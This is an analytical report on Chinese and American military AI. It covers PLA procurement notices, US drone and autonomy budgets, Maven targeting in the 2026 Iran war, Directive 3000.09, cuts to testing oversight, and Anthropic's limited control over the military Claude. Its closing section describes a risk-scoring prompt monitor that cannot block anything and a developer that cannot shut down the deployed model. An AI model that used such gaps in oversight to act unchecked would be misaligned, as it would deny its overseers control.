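Probasco and the other two researchers work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected notices from January 2023 to December 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid, asked them for prices or announced what it planned to buy. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to identify the notices related to AI. The model also translated the notices and extracted details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

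This produced more than 9,000 requests, but the total is not a count of AI weapons, because the definition was broad enough to include data collection, specialised chips, autonomous vehicles and virtual-reality equipment. The researchers did not count the requests for each military task, because some notices were too vague and others covered several tasks.

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three. Units wanted software that could recognise ships, ground targets and camouflaged people in images, help missiles tell a target from background clutter, and improve torpedo homing. Software that only finds ships is decision support, but engineers could later build it into an autonomous weapon.

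The requests for sensing ranged from cleaning up a weak signal to combining data from many kinds of sensor. A notable number concerned the sea. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. Software has to be trained on normal underwater conditions before it can detect anomalies, so units asked for data on background noise, salinity and temperature. Sound bends as it passes between warm and cold layers of water, which can hide a submarine from sonar. Fishermen and oceanographers want the same data, but Probasco and colleagues assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

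One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 320 kilometres. Others were for programs that would search news and social media to predict unrest and political tension abroad. The CSET researchers worry about how China's leaders would interpret American signals in a crisis if they came to rely on such programs.

The PLA was unusually open in its requests for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. One request was for a "fake sample library" drawn from public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. An operator could search it, replace a person's face in a video or generate a new scene with sound. Another was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. The PLA also wants to detect other people's fakes, and one unit requested four detection models and three sets of test data.

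### What a purchase request proves

A request shows only what a unit wanted, not whether a company delivered a working system or soldiers used it. The US Army's IVAS headset got well past the request stage but never came into regular use.

The CSET collection has no classified documents or requests for major weapons, so it leans towards things the PLA was willing to discuss with civilian companies. Most budgets were small, and many contractors had only three to six months to finish, which suggests the projects were trials and prototypes. The researchers also interpreted some notices generously. In the notices about space, "target" may mean any object that a sensor detects, and "algorithm" may mean an ordinary orbit calculation.

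The notices are no longer online, and the CSET researchers left out references to individual ones because the notices are sensitive, though they invite readers to ask about sources. The requests are still documented evidence, but outsiders can't look up quotations themselves and depend on one team's copies. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025) and the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also examine similar notices, so the general picture is probably right.

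### What Chinese experts think is missing

Chinese specialists sound less confident in China's military AI than American officials who fear it. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and 59 of them discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most authors thought the United States was ahead.

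Many of them worried about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA keeps some records on paper and seldom digitises them. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training software, and exercises are less intense than battles. Even real battlefield data would be hard to label correctly, because enemies try to deceive each other. The PLA may be drawing on experience from elsewhere, as one request in the CSET collection was for software to translate Ukrainian documents and images.

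The authors also wrote that Chinese sensors were worse than the best foreign ones, especially underwater, and that the PLA had trouble combining radar, sonar and optical data. Communication links could not carry enough video from drones. Several authors distrusted the AI itself. They feared that commanders would get recommendations nobody could explain, that an enemy could fool image recognition with doctored inputs, and that errors could start or widen a war.

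Many of the purchase requests seem intended to fix these problems, particularly those for undersea sensing and combining data. This suggests that the problems were real and that the PLA took them seriously. The articles are limited as evidence, since their authors may not have known about secret progress or may have censored themselves, and some may have described gaps in the hope of getting money to close them. The articles also predate the rapid improvement of Chinese language models, though better language models don't supply combat records or more sensitive underwater microphones.

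### Military-civil fusion in practice

Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The winners included 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least twice.

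Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. But eleven of the fifteen biggest individual winners were still state companies or defence-linked institutes. The researchers could not establish whether government policy had caused the newcomers' success, and they think many of these companies have informal ties to the state.

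The 2,090 awards that listed a price totaled a modest $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. The number of awards made between May and December rose about 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%, apparently because they divided by the later figure.

The PLA can use civilian AI without buying it from the developer. For example, anyone can download the models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, and other companies then build military tools around them. Private firms won most of the contracts for these tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A State Department spokesperson, speaking to Reuters, claimed that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services.

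Specialists at a PLA artillery academy found one of DeepSeek's largest models too big to run on small drones. A smaller model's reasoning was shallower, and its output sometimes included reckless tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

The PLA has since looked at other models. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that it had explored using Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, as well as DeepSeek's, on isolated military networks. People linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had also visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading AI company, most recently in August. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) notes that what they discussed is unknown.

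### American chips

The PLA also wants American hardware. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. The United States does not allow companies to export these chips to China. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes the request as one of hundreds for advanced American-designed hardware since 2023.

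WireScreen, a company that studies Chinese business records, found Nvidia's older A100 chip in 177 procurement records from 2019 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026). WireScreen concluded that export controls had caused failed tenders and shortages but had not cut off the PLA's supply. Some of the chips in use may predate the controls. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked academics that mentioned the A100, but could not tell when the chips had left the United States. The same institutions filed 15 applications that mentioned Huawei's Chinese-made alternative.

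Nvidia's spokesman replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show (Tom's Hardware). He has a point about training a leading model, but running one takes far fewer chips. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size the laboratory wanted to use, takes up about 140 gigabytes at ordinary precision, which just fits on two H100s. Sixteen chips are therefore plenty for a laboratory's research, though not for building a rival to DeepSeek.

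McFaul and Bresnick want stricter export controls, partly because companies such as DeepSeek trained their models on American-designed chips. Controls could slow the development of new models, but the PLA could keep using those it has already downloaded. Chinese researchers have also reportedly used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train AI for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*), which doesn't require smuggled chips.

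### The 2025 parade and the Norinco vehicle

On 3 September 2025 China marked 80 years since the end of the Second World War with a parade in Beijing. According to The Decoder, it featured unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The parade showed that these machines, or at least their shells, existed and that the government wanted people to see them. Spectators could not tell from the parade alone whether the aircraft's software could follow a pilot through a fight, or which machines regular units had received.

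In February 2025, the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements as an early showcase of DeepSeek in the military. Neither Norinco nor DeepSeek answered questions from Reuters, so outsiders do not know what the language model does in the vehicle. It probably interprets orders or helps with planning, since steering at that speed calls for faster and more specialised software. The P60 appears from public evidence to be a prototype, and no published test shows how it performs.

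Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also unrealistic, because the planners would have to work around the clock and finish a scenario every 17 seconds, which no military staff does. The system may be fast, but these figures don't measure the quality of its plans.

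### Robot dogs and humanoids

Four-legged robots are closer to military service than humanoids. State media have published images of military drills with armed robot dogs made by the Chinese company Unitree. The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the state broadcaster showed a newer robot "wolf" and said it could shoot accurately and replace soldiers in dangerous places. The images are reasonable evidence that soldiers have tried such machines, but the accuracy is an official claim, and a drill held in front of cameras is not a demanding test.

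The best source on humanoid robots is a September 2026 Reuters investigation by Baptista, who reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, patents, studies and company documents. Baptista found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit, but the records do show growing interest. The PLA issued a tender for a humanoid in May 2025, though Baptista could not determine whether the PLA ever received the robot. In June 2026, the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label data on how such robots see and move.

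The document most directly about combat is an August 2025 study by researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology. They modelled an assault in which six robots help two teams of soldiers clear an occupied building room by room. The robots could include a mix of humanoids, robot dogs and vehicles. The study assumed equipment that might exist in five to ten years. It did not specify what weapons the robots would carry, when the robots could fire or what they would do if they met civilians.

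The machines that exist are more modest. Norinco advertises a full-size humanoid called Fuxi for sentry duty, patrols and reconnaissance, and a person can operate it by remote control. At a military cadets' event in Nanjing, the PLA demonstrated a combat robot that copied the movements of a person wearing motion sensors, according to NextGen Defense. Remote control avoids the hardest problem, letting the robot decide, but it ties up an operator and needs a link that an enemy can jam. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reported that China held another display in early December 2026, unveiling a humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work.

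The PLA can draw on a large civilian robotics industry. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, though the sector still depends on Nvidia's chips and software, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. Their legs and hands are useful on stairs, in tunnels and inside ships, but robots with wheels, tracks or four legs are usually cheaper for simpler scouting and carrying.

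*Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026) showed that AI had generated viral videos of Chinese humanoid robots at rifle practice. Posts on X in February 2026 had claimed the footage was real, and one said China had deployed more than 10,000 robot soldiers. In the footage, a rifle magazine vanished between frames and a robot passed through a stack of sandbags. The videos had also appeared on the Chinese site Bilibili with an AI label, which the people who spread them left out. The PLA contributed to the confusion in December 2025, when its Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, released an AI-generated montage of robots overwhelming the island's defences.

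China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control. An article in the PLA's newspaper had already discussed letting a humanoid robot fire at a living target after a human had verified the target, which might satisfy that rule. Such a robot is still some way off. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in November 2025 that humanoids had unsolved problems with movement, perception and intelligence. Wang expects that the robots "will stream onto the battlefield" if engineers solve these problems and factories bring down the cost.

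## 2023 to December 2026: AI and autonomous weapons in the American military

American forces used AI to help find targets in the 2026 war with Iran, so the technology is well past the small trials that make up most of China's public record. How much AI contributed is unclear, because the published total of targets struck does not show how the military found them. American plans for autonomous weapons are less advanced. The Pentagon requested about $55 billion in 2027 funding for a single drone organisation, but by December 2026 Congress seemed unlikely to provide most of it.

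### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. She said they would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The drones had to be cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them, and the Pentagon expected to spend about $1 billion over two budget years. One of the first systems it chose was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition already in production.

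By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received hundreds of drones rather than thousands, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal exposed a string of test failures, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). The Journal reported that some drones were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. Officials had also struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different companies. In a Navy test off California that summer, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, according to Reuters.

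Adding hundreds of new drones in two years is quick by Pentagon standards. But Hicks had promised enough to offset China's numbers, and Ukraine built well over a million drones in 2024. More money could fix the drone shortage sooner than the software problems.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the effort to Special Operations Command and renamed it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG. Officials have been "tight-lipped" about the group's progress, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

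### The AI Acceleration Strategy

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memo known as the AI Acceleration Strategy. He wrote that the military had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He wanted new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive many internal rules. He also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from adding their own limits.

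The memo launched seven "pace-setting projects". In Swarm Forge, units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network is developing AI agents to help manage battles, from planning to strike. Other projects are for intelligence, simulation and office work. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that in June President Trump also ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

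Hegseth's argument is strongest where mistakes are easy to correct. If a chatbot drafts a bad memo, a clerk can fix it, and the military loses more by waiting a year for a better chatbot. A strike on the wrong building can't be undone, but the strategy applies the same general rule about risk to both kinds of work. Rushing can also waste time, as it did with the Army's IVAS headset.

The case for hurrying also depends on how fast rivals are moving. Most of the PLA's published AI purchases were small experiments, and most Chinese specialists who wrote about the obstacles from 2020 to 2022 thought the United States was ahead. China may have moved faster since then, or in secret, but the public evidence does not show that the United States would lose its lead by spending a few extra months on testing.

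### What the $55 billion and the $13 billion cover

News reports have put American spending on autonomous systems at both "about $55 billion" and "over $13 billion". The two figures cover different years and different things, and both come from requests to Congress, not records of money spent.

The smaller figure, usually given as $13.4 billion, is the Pentagon's fiscal year 2026 request for autonomous and remotely operated systems in all the armed services. An official gave a breakdown in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for vessels on the water, $734 million for underwater systems, $210 million for ground vehicles and $1.2 billion for the software that links them. These add up to about $13.2 billion, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across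 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money scattered across 62 procurement documents and 286 others, which makes it hard for anyone to manage or check.

The larger figure, $54.6 billion, is the 2027 request for DAWG alone. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) divides it into $1 billion of ordinary annual funding and $53.6 billion of one-time "mandatory" money. News reports that give $53.6 billion omit the ordinary funding.

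| Figure | Budget year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $225.9 million | 2026, received | DAWG alone |
| $13.4 billion | 2026, requested | Autonomous and remotely operated systems across the department |
| $54.6 billion | 2027, requested | DAWG alone, including defences against drones |
| $74.2 billion | 2027, requested | DAWG's one-time money plus $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons |

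The last total comes from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) apparently also includes DAWG's $1 billion of ordinary funding.

DAWG's budget would grow by more than 24,000%, but that figure compares a small testing office with a fund for much of the military's drone effort. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts", but the separate $20.6 billion also includes large programmes, such as the drones designed to fly beside piloted fighters. A fairer comparison is between the $13.4 billion for 2026 and the $74.2 billion for 2027, which is about five and a half times as much. DAWG's share of the 2027 total includes $14.4 billion for defending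 against drones, which the 2026 breakdown does not list. Without that money, the 2027 total is about four and a half times the 2026 figure.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion, less than a third, to buying unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles. Another $14.4 billion is for counter-drone defences, which would help protect more than 250 sites. Logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms, would take $13.5 billion, and training and other support for the people who operate the machines would take $4.3 billion. Only $4.5 billion, about 8%, is for software that lets machines work together, which Replicator had struggled with. The department called the whole sum a "multi-year investment", so it did not expect to spend it all in 2027.

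The Pentagon's entire $53.6 billion request for drones is on one line of the research budget, under a heading for prototypes, although much of it would buy finished equipment. Procurement lines usually list the quantity of each item the military wants. This line lists neither the types of drones nor the quantities, and the department keeps further details classified.

The same package included a request for $46 billion for AI computing, nearly as much as for DAWG. The department wants to replace scattered groups of chips with large, mostly government-owned computing centres and with smaller units in containers that troops can take into the field. The department also requested $500 million for the strategy's pace-setting projects and $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", a term it did not explain publicly.

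### Whether Congress will pay

The one-time money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called relying on this money a bet. None of the congressional spending bills included it by August 2026, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). The bills that the Congressional Research Service reviewed in September supported only DAWG's $1 billion, which would still be more than four times what the group received in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to withhold part of DAWG's money and part of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

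In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that any smaller bill would have to fill the gap left by military operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Senators preserved part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion into the regular budget. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the bill provides $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a missile-defence project. If all of that came from the $69 billion, about $19 billion would be left for the rest of the package. DAWG could then receive at most about a third of its request, and it would have to compete with other programmes for the money.

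The senators objected more to one-time funding than to the drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, which one-time money cannot promise. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. This is a good argument for funding drones gradually, especially when DAWG has published so little about what it achieved with its first $225.9 million.

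### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. It is meant to have a four-star commander and to be a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. It would also have "service-like authorities", which presumably means some power to buy its own equipment and train its own people. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, rather than the value of any one type of drone. He wants engineers and companies to work directly with the troops who use their machines, so they can change designs quickly.

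The command does not exist yet. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the team. It is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army.

West and Strasiser set out their schedule in a one-page memo dated 30 November, which Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) made public on 2 December. By 4 December they were to send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on new career fields for robotics. They have until 31 December to discuss the command's powers with Congress, and the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin some of its work ("initial operational capability") by 1 October 2027.

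A new combatant command needs approval from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included permission for a robotic and autonomous systems command in its version of the annual defence bill, but that bill had not become law by early September. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably create a smaller organisation that way, though it might lack the buying powers he considers essential.

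AutoWarCom is at least the third new body for drones in about a year. DAWG came first, and in July 2026 Hegseth created a manager for all unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). Hegseth had also planned a smaller "sub-unified" command, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in its review of the budget. A single command could end the overlap that left money scattered across 348 budget lines, but deciding which body is in charge of what will take time.

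### How Maven turns sensor data into a target

Project Maven began in 2017 with software that labelled objects in drone video, because the military was collecting far more footage than analysts could watch. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is built around software from Palantir. It is a decision support system with no weapons of its own.

Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals provide the data. Image-recognition models, trained on many labelled examples, search the pictures for shapes that resemble a missile launcher or a tank. Each match is only probable. The software locates it and plots it on a shared map, alongside other intelligence about the same spot and the positions of friendly forces.

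An analyst then has to decide whether the match is real and a lawful target by checking it against other evidence and a list of protected places such as hospitals. If the analyst nominates the target, the software can suggest which aircraft or missile to use, based on distance, fuel and available munitions. A commander approves or rejects the strike, often with a lawyer's advice. Afterwards, new images help analysts judge the damage.

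The system's main benefit is speed. Probasco, who also studied the PLA's purchase requests, reported in 2024 that an American corps using Maven had matched the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. That year an officer told Bloomberg that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with the system, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, a person still makes each decision but has 45 seconds to make it, which leaves little time to do more than check that the software's recommendation looks reasonable.

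Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Image recognition has probably improved since then, but the figures still show why it is risky to shorten the analyst's check.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military reported striking about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. US Central Command ran the American campaign. In March its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools were helping his forces sift through huge amounts of data in seconds. He said people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Press reports named Maven as one of the main systems and said it included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

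There is therefore good evidence that the military used AI for targeting in this war. Cooper's statements about its speed and human control are official claims, and the total of 13,000 does not show whether either is true. To measure AI's contribution, an outsider would need to know how many targets the software found first, how many of its suggestions people rejected and how long each decision took. Many of the targets were probably air bases, missile sites and headquarters that American intelligence had known about for years and that planners would have listed without AI.

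The pace of the strikes isn't proof either. In 2003 American and allied aircraft attacked nearly 20,000 aim points in Iraq in about a month, without anything like Maven. One target can include several aim points, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the 2003 campaign shows that a large air force can strike hundreds of places a day with older methods. AI may have let fewer people do the same work or helped them find mobile launchers sooner, but the total number of strikes would not show either benefit.

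The worst known error came on the first day, when a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. In March, news organisations reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Unnamed officials said the targeters had used outdated intelligence that still showed the building as part of the base.

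According to that account, the cause was an old entry in a database rather than a mistake by an image-recognition model, and the public evidence does not show that AI selected the school. But a system like Maven draws on the same databases, so it can spread an error faster, and an analyst who checks its proposal against the same wrong entry will find that they match. AI can also help prevent such errors if the military uses it to check entries against other evidence. In this case, it could have compared the entry with recent satellite pictures and detected a playground.

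People outside the targeting teams might also have caught the mistake, but in 2025 the Pentagon had begun cutting the offices that worked to prevent civilian deaths. That May, Hegseth also reduced the independent testing office, which had exposed the faults in the IVAS headset, to fewer than 50 staff. Neither cut is known to have caused the strike on the school, but both left fewer people assigned to look for this kind of failure.

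### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but sets conditions for building and using them. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask the operator for further instructions. Lawyers must review the weapon, and operators need training and controls they can understand.

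Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this review "incredibly rigorous". Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend a base or vehicle against a sudden attack, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military has an urgent need.

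The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart of the approval steps and a working group to help officials through them, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

Maven was the AI that mattered most in the Iran war, but it does not need the senior review, the Pentagon's best-known check on military autonomy, because people select the targets and other systems attack them. Maven is still subject to other rules, including the law of war and the military's targeting procedures.

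### Whether to change the directive

Trump's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. His order also called for annual reviews after that. In late July, an analysis in Just Security described the update as pending. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without releasing it.

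The main reason to change the policy is that the technology has outpaced it. The first revision came more than ten years after the original, and the 2023 text predates the AI agents that the military now wants to use to manage battles. CSIS proposes a wider definition that covers software as well as drones, which would bring some targeting systems under the review.

Human Rights Watch (2023), by contrast, wants stricter rules. It objects that the Pentagon can waive its own review and that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. It has called for open reviews, few waivers and an international treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The complaint about openness is hard to answer because the public cannot know how often the review has stopped or improved a weapon.

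Supporters of keeping the directive largely as it is can point out that it bans nothing. Before he oversaw its 2023 revision at the Pentagon, Horowitz said the directive's "fundamental approach" was sound. If officials and companies avoid autonomous weapons because they wrongly believe the directive forbids them, a clearer explanation would help more than a looser rule. There is also little sign that the review caused the American delays. Replicator fell short because of unreliable drones, slow production and poor software, and DAWG's large budget is stuck in Congress. A weaker directive would solve none of these problems and could let an unreliable weapon reach the troops sooner.

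An annual review is harder to judge. It makes sense for the definitions, because companies can change the software in a small drone within weeks. But if the approval tests also changed every year, a weapon that took three years to develop could face three sets of rules, and officials under pressure to move faster would have a chance every year to relax the tests.

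## What secrecy hides and what outsiders can still establish

Outsiders can often find out that a large military programme exists. They seldom learn how often its products fail, how they were tested or whether the test subjects agreed to take part. In the United States, legislators, auditors and testers can see some of this on the public's behalf, but since 2025 the testers have had far fewer staff. China has no comparable outside check.

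### Secret budgets and special access programmes

Hundreds of American officials can classify information, and the Pentagon admits that the system works badly. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes an October memo in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" and slow release of information. In an August notice, the Pentagon had mentioned frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. If officials classify so many ordinary documents, a programme's secrecy is weak evidence that it is doing anything remarkable.

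A person with a security clearance can read about a special access programme only if officials have also added them to that programme's list. American law requires the Pentagon to report on these programmes every year to the defence committees of Congress, but the defence secretary can exempt the most sensitive ones, so that only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee receive the details. Those members can ask questions and try to cut the money, but they can't tell voters what they learned or ask an outside scientist whether the programme makes sense.

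The public budget usually gives only a total for classified work, as with DARPA's classified line in 2003. Congress's auditors at GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general can investigate further, though the Pentagon checks their reports for secrets before the public sees them.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, is especially useful to outsiders because it has published unclassified results every year and its staff neither buy nor sell the weapons they judge. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. Its account of the Army's IVAS headset is a good example of its work.

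On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. He expected the order to save more than $300 million a year. It reduced the office to 30 authorised civilian posts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the earlier number as 126, but the posts in the tables of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. By January 2026 the office had 45.

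The office oversaw 173 weapon programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024. Some of that drop was harmless. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that, according to employees interviewed by GAO, some programmes left the list because the military had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office had decided they no longer needed oversight. The list had grown from 237 programmes in 2021 before the cuts, but the 2025 total is still 27% below the 2021 figure.

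The office's oversight is weakest for the Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the main fast-track route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid the realistic tests the law normally requires. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee fast-track and classified programmes.

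In August 2026 a group of Democratic legislators wrote to Hegseth demanding that he reverse the cuts. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), draws on slides from GAO's audit. Some remaining staff had taken on programmes in fields they did not know. When Hegseth ended the office's support contract, they lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. They also had too little secure space for classified work. GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

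In the letter, the legislators also complain that by 31 July the Pentagon had removed all the office's annual reports from its website. They argue that this breaks a law requiring an unclassified version whenever a report is secret or restricted. The passage they quote requires the office to send that version to Congress, which is different from posting it online. But the reports were already unclassified, so protecting secrets does not explain their removal. The legislators oppose the cuts and chose evidence that supports their case, though most of it comes from GAO.

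### China and Europe

China's state secrets law has three levels of secrecy. Since a 2024 revision, it has also required agencies to protect "work secrets", a loose category for information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. This category gives officials a reason to withhold almost anything, and it may partly explain why the PLA's AI purchase notices are no longer online.

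The PLA has auditors and discipline inspectors, but they answer to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the troops. No independent office publishes the PLA's test results. News of failures is more likely to come from a purge. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for corruption. He had earlier run the PLA's equipment department, so the announcement was a sign that something had gone wrong in buying weapons, but it did not identify any weapon that worked badly as a result.

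In Europe, each country decides how much to reveal. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold any information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Act excludes military systems, which also leaves their inspection to national law. EU auditors can follow the Union's own grants, but they have no right to examine how a French regiment uses its software.

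National parliaments vary in what they can demand. The defence committee of Germany's Bundestag can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information about special forces altogether. This leaves a large gap in a study of enhancement, because special forces are often the first troops to try new equipment and drugs.

### What Anthropic could know about the use of Claude

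Companies also keep secrets, including how they train a model and what their contracts allow. But on a classified network, a company may know less than its customer. The best public evidence of this comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because two lawsuits in 2026 put internal memos, emails and sworn statements on the record.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", in line with Hegseth's AI strategy. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, but the company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the military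 six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was reportedly still part of the Maven targeting system.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands over a finished model and has no access to it afterwards. It cannot read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The military version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Before troops use a new version, the military and cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company can influence how the model works for the military only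 before deployment.

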